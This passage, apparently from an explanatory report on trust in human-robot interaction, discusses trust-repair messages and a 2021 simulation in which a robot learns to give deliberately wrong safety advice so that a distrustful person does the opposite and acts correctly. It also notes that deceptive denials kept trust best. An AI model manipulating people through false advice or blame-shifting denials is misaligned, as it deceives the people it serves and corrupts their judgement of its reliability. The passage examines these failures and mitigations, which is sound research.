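| Long explanation | 74% | 10% |
| Apology and promise | 67% | 4% |

Denial was best for keeping trust, and a long explanation was best for repairing it. But the failures occurred at random, so neither the denials nor the explanations described a real cause, and the robot was equally reliable whatever the message. The researchers warn against denials that deceive people or shift the blame, and accept only truthful ones.

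Repairing trust would have lowered people's expected scores in the study. A manual delivery earned 30 points. An autonomous delivery earned 50 points if it succeeded and lost 100 if it failed, so at a 75% success rate it averaged 0.75 × 50 − 0.25 × 100 = 12.5 points. Yet people with high trust chose autonomous delivery at least 91% of the time, while people with low trust chose it about half the time. The scoring leaves out the time and effort of steering, however.

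Planning for performance instead of trust does not remove the danger. Guo, Shi and Yang (2021), in *Reverse Psychology in Trust-Aware Human-Robot Interaction*, simulated a robot that advises a person whether to wear protective gear before entering a building. In one version, the simulated person did the opposite of the advice when trust was low. The robot's best plan was then to give wrong advice deliberately, which kept trust low and led the person to the right action. The problem disappeared when the simulated person ignored distrusted advice and used their own judgement.

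Guo and colleagues largely stopped the manipulation by giving the robot a bonus for gaining trust, which shrank as the mission went on. The bonus reduced performance only slightly when trust started high, but when trust started low, the average score fell from −768 to −833 in one comparison. The robot earned the bonus only when its advice turned out to be correct, so it could not collect it through empty reassurance.

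A designer could apply the same principle by letting a field robot build trust only through real successes, accurate explanations and requests for help with tasks it often fails. If test runs show that operators are missing more of the robot's failures, the robot should stop trying to raise their trust, even if its estimate of their trust is still below the target.
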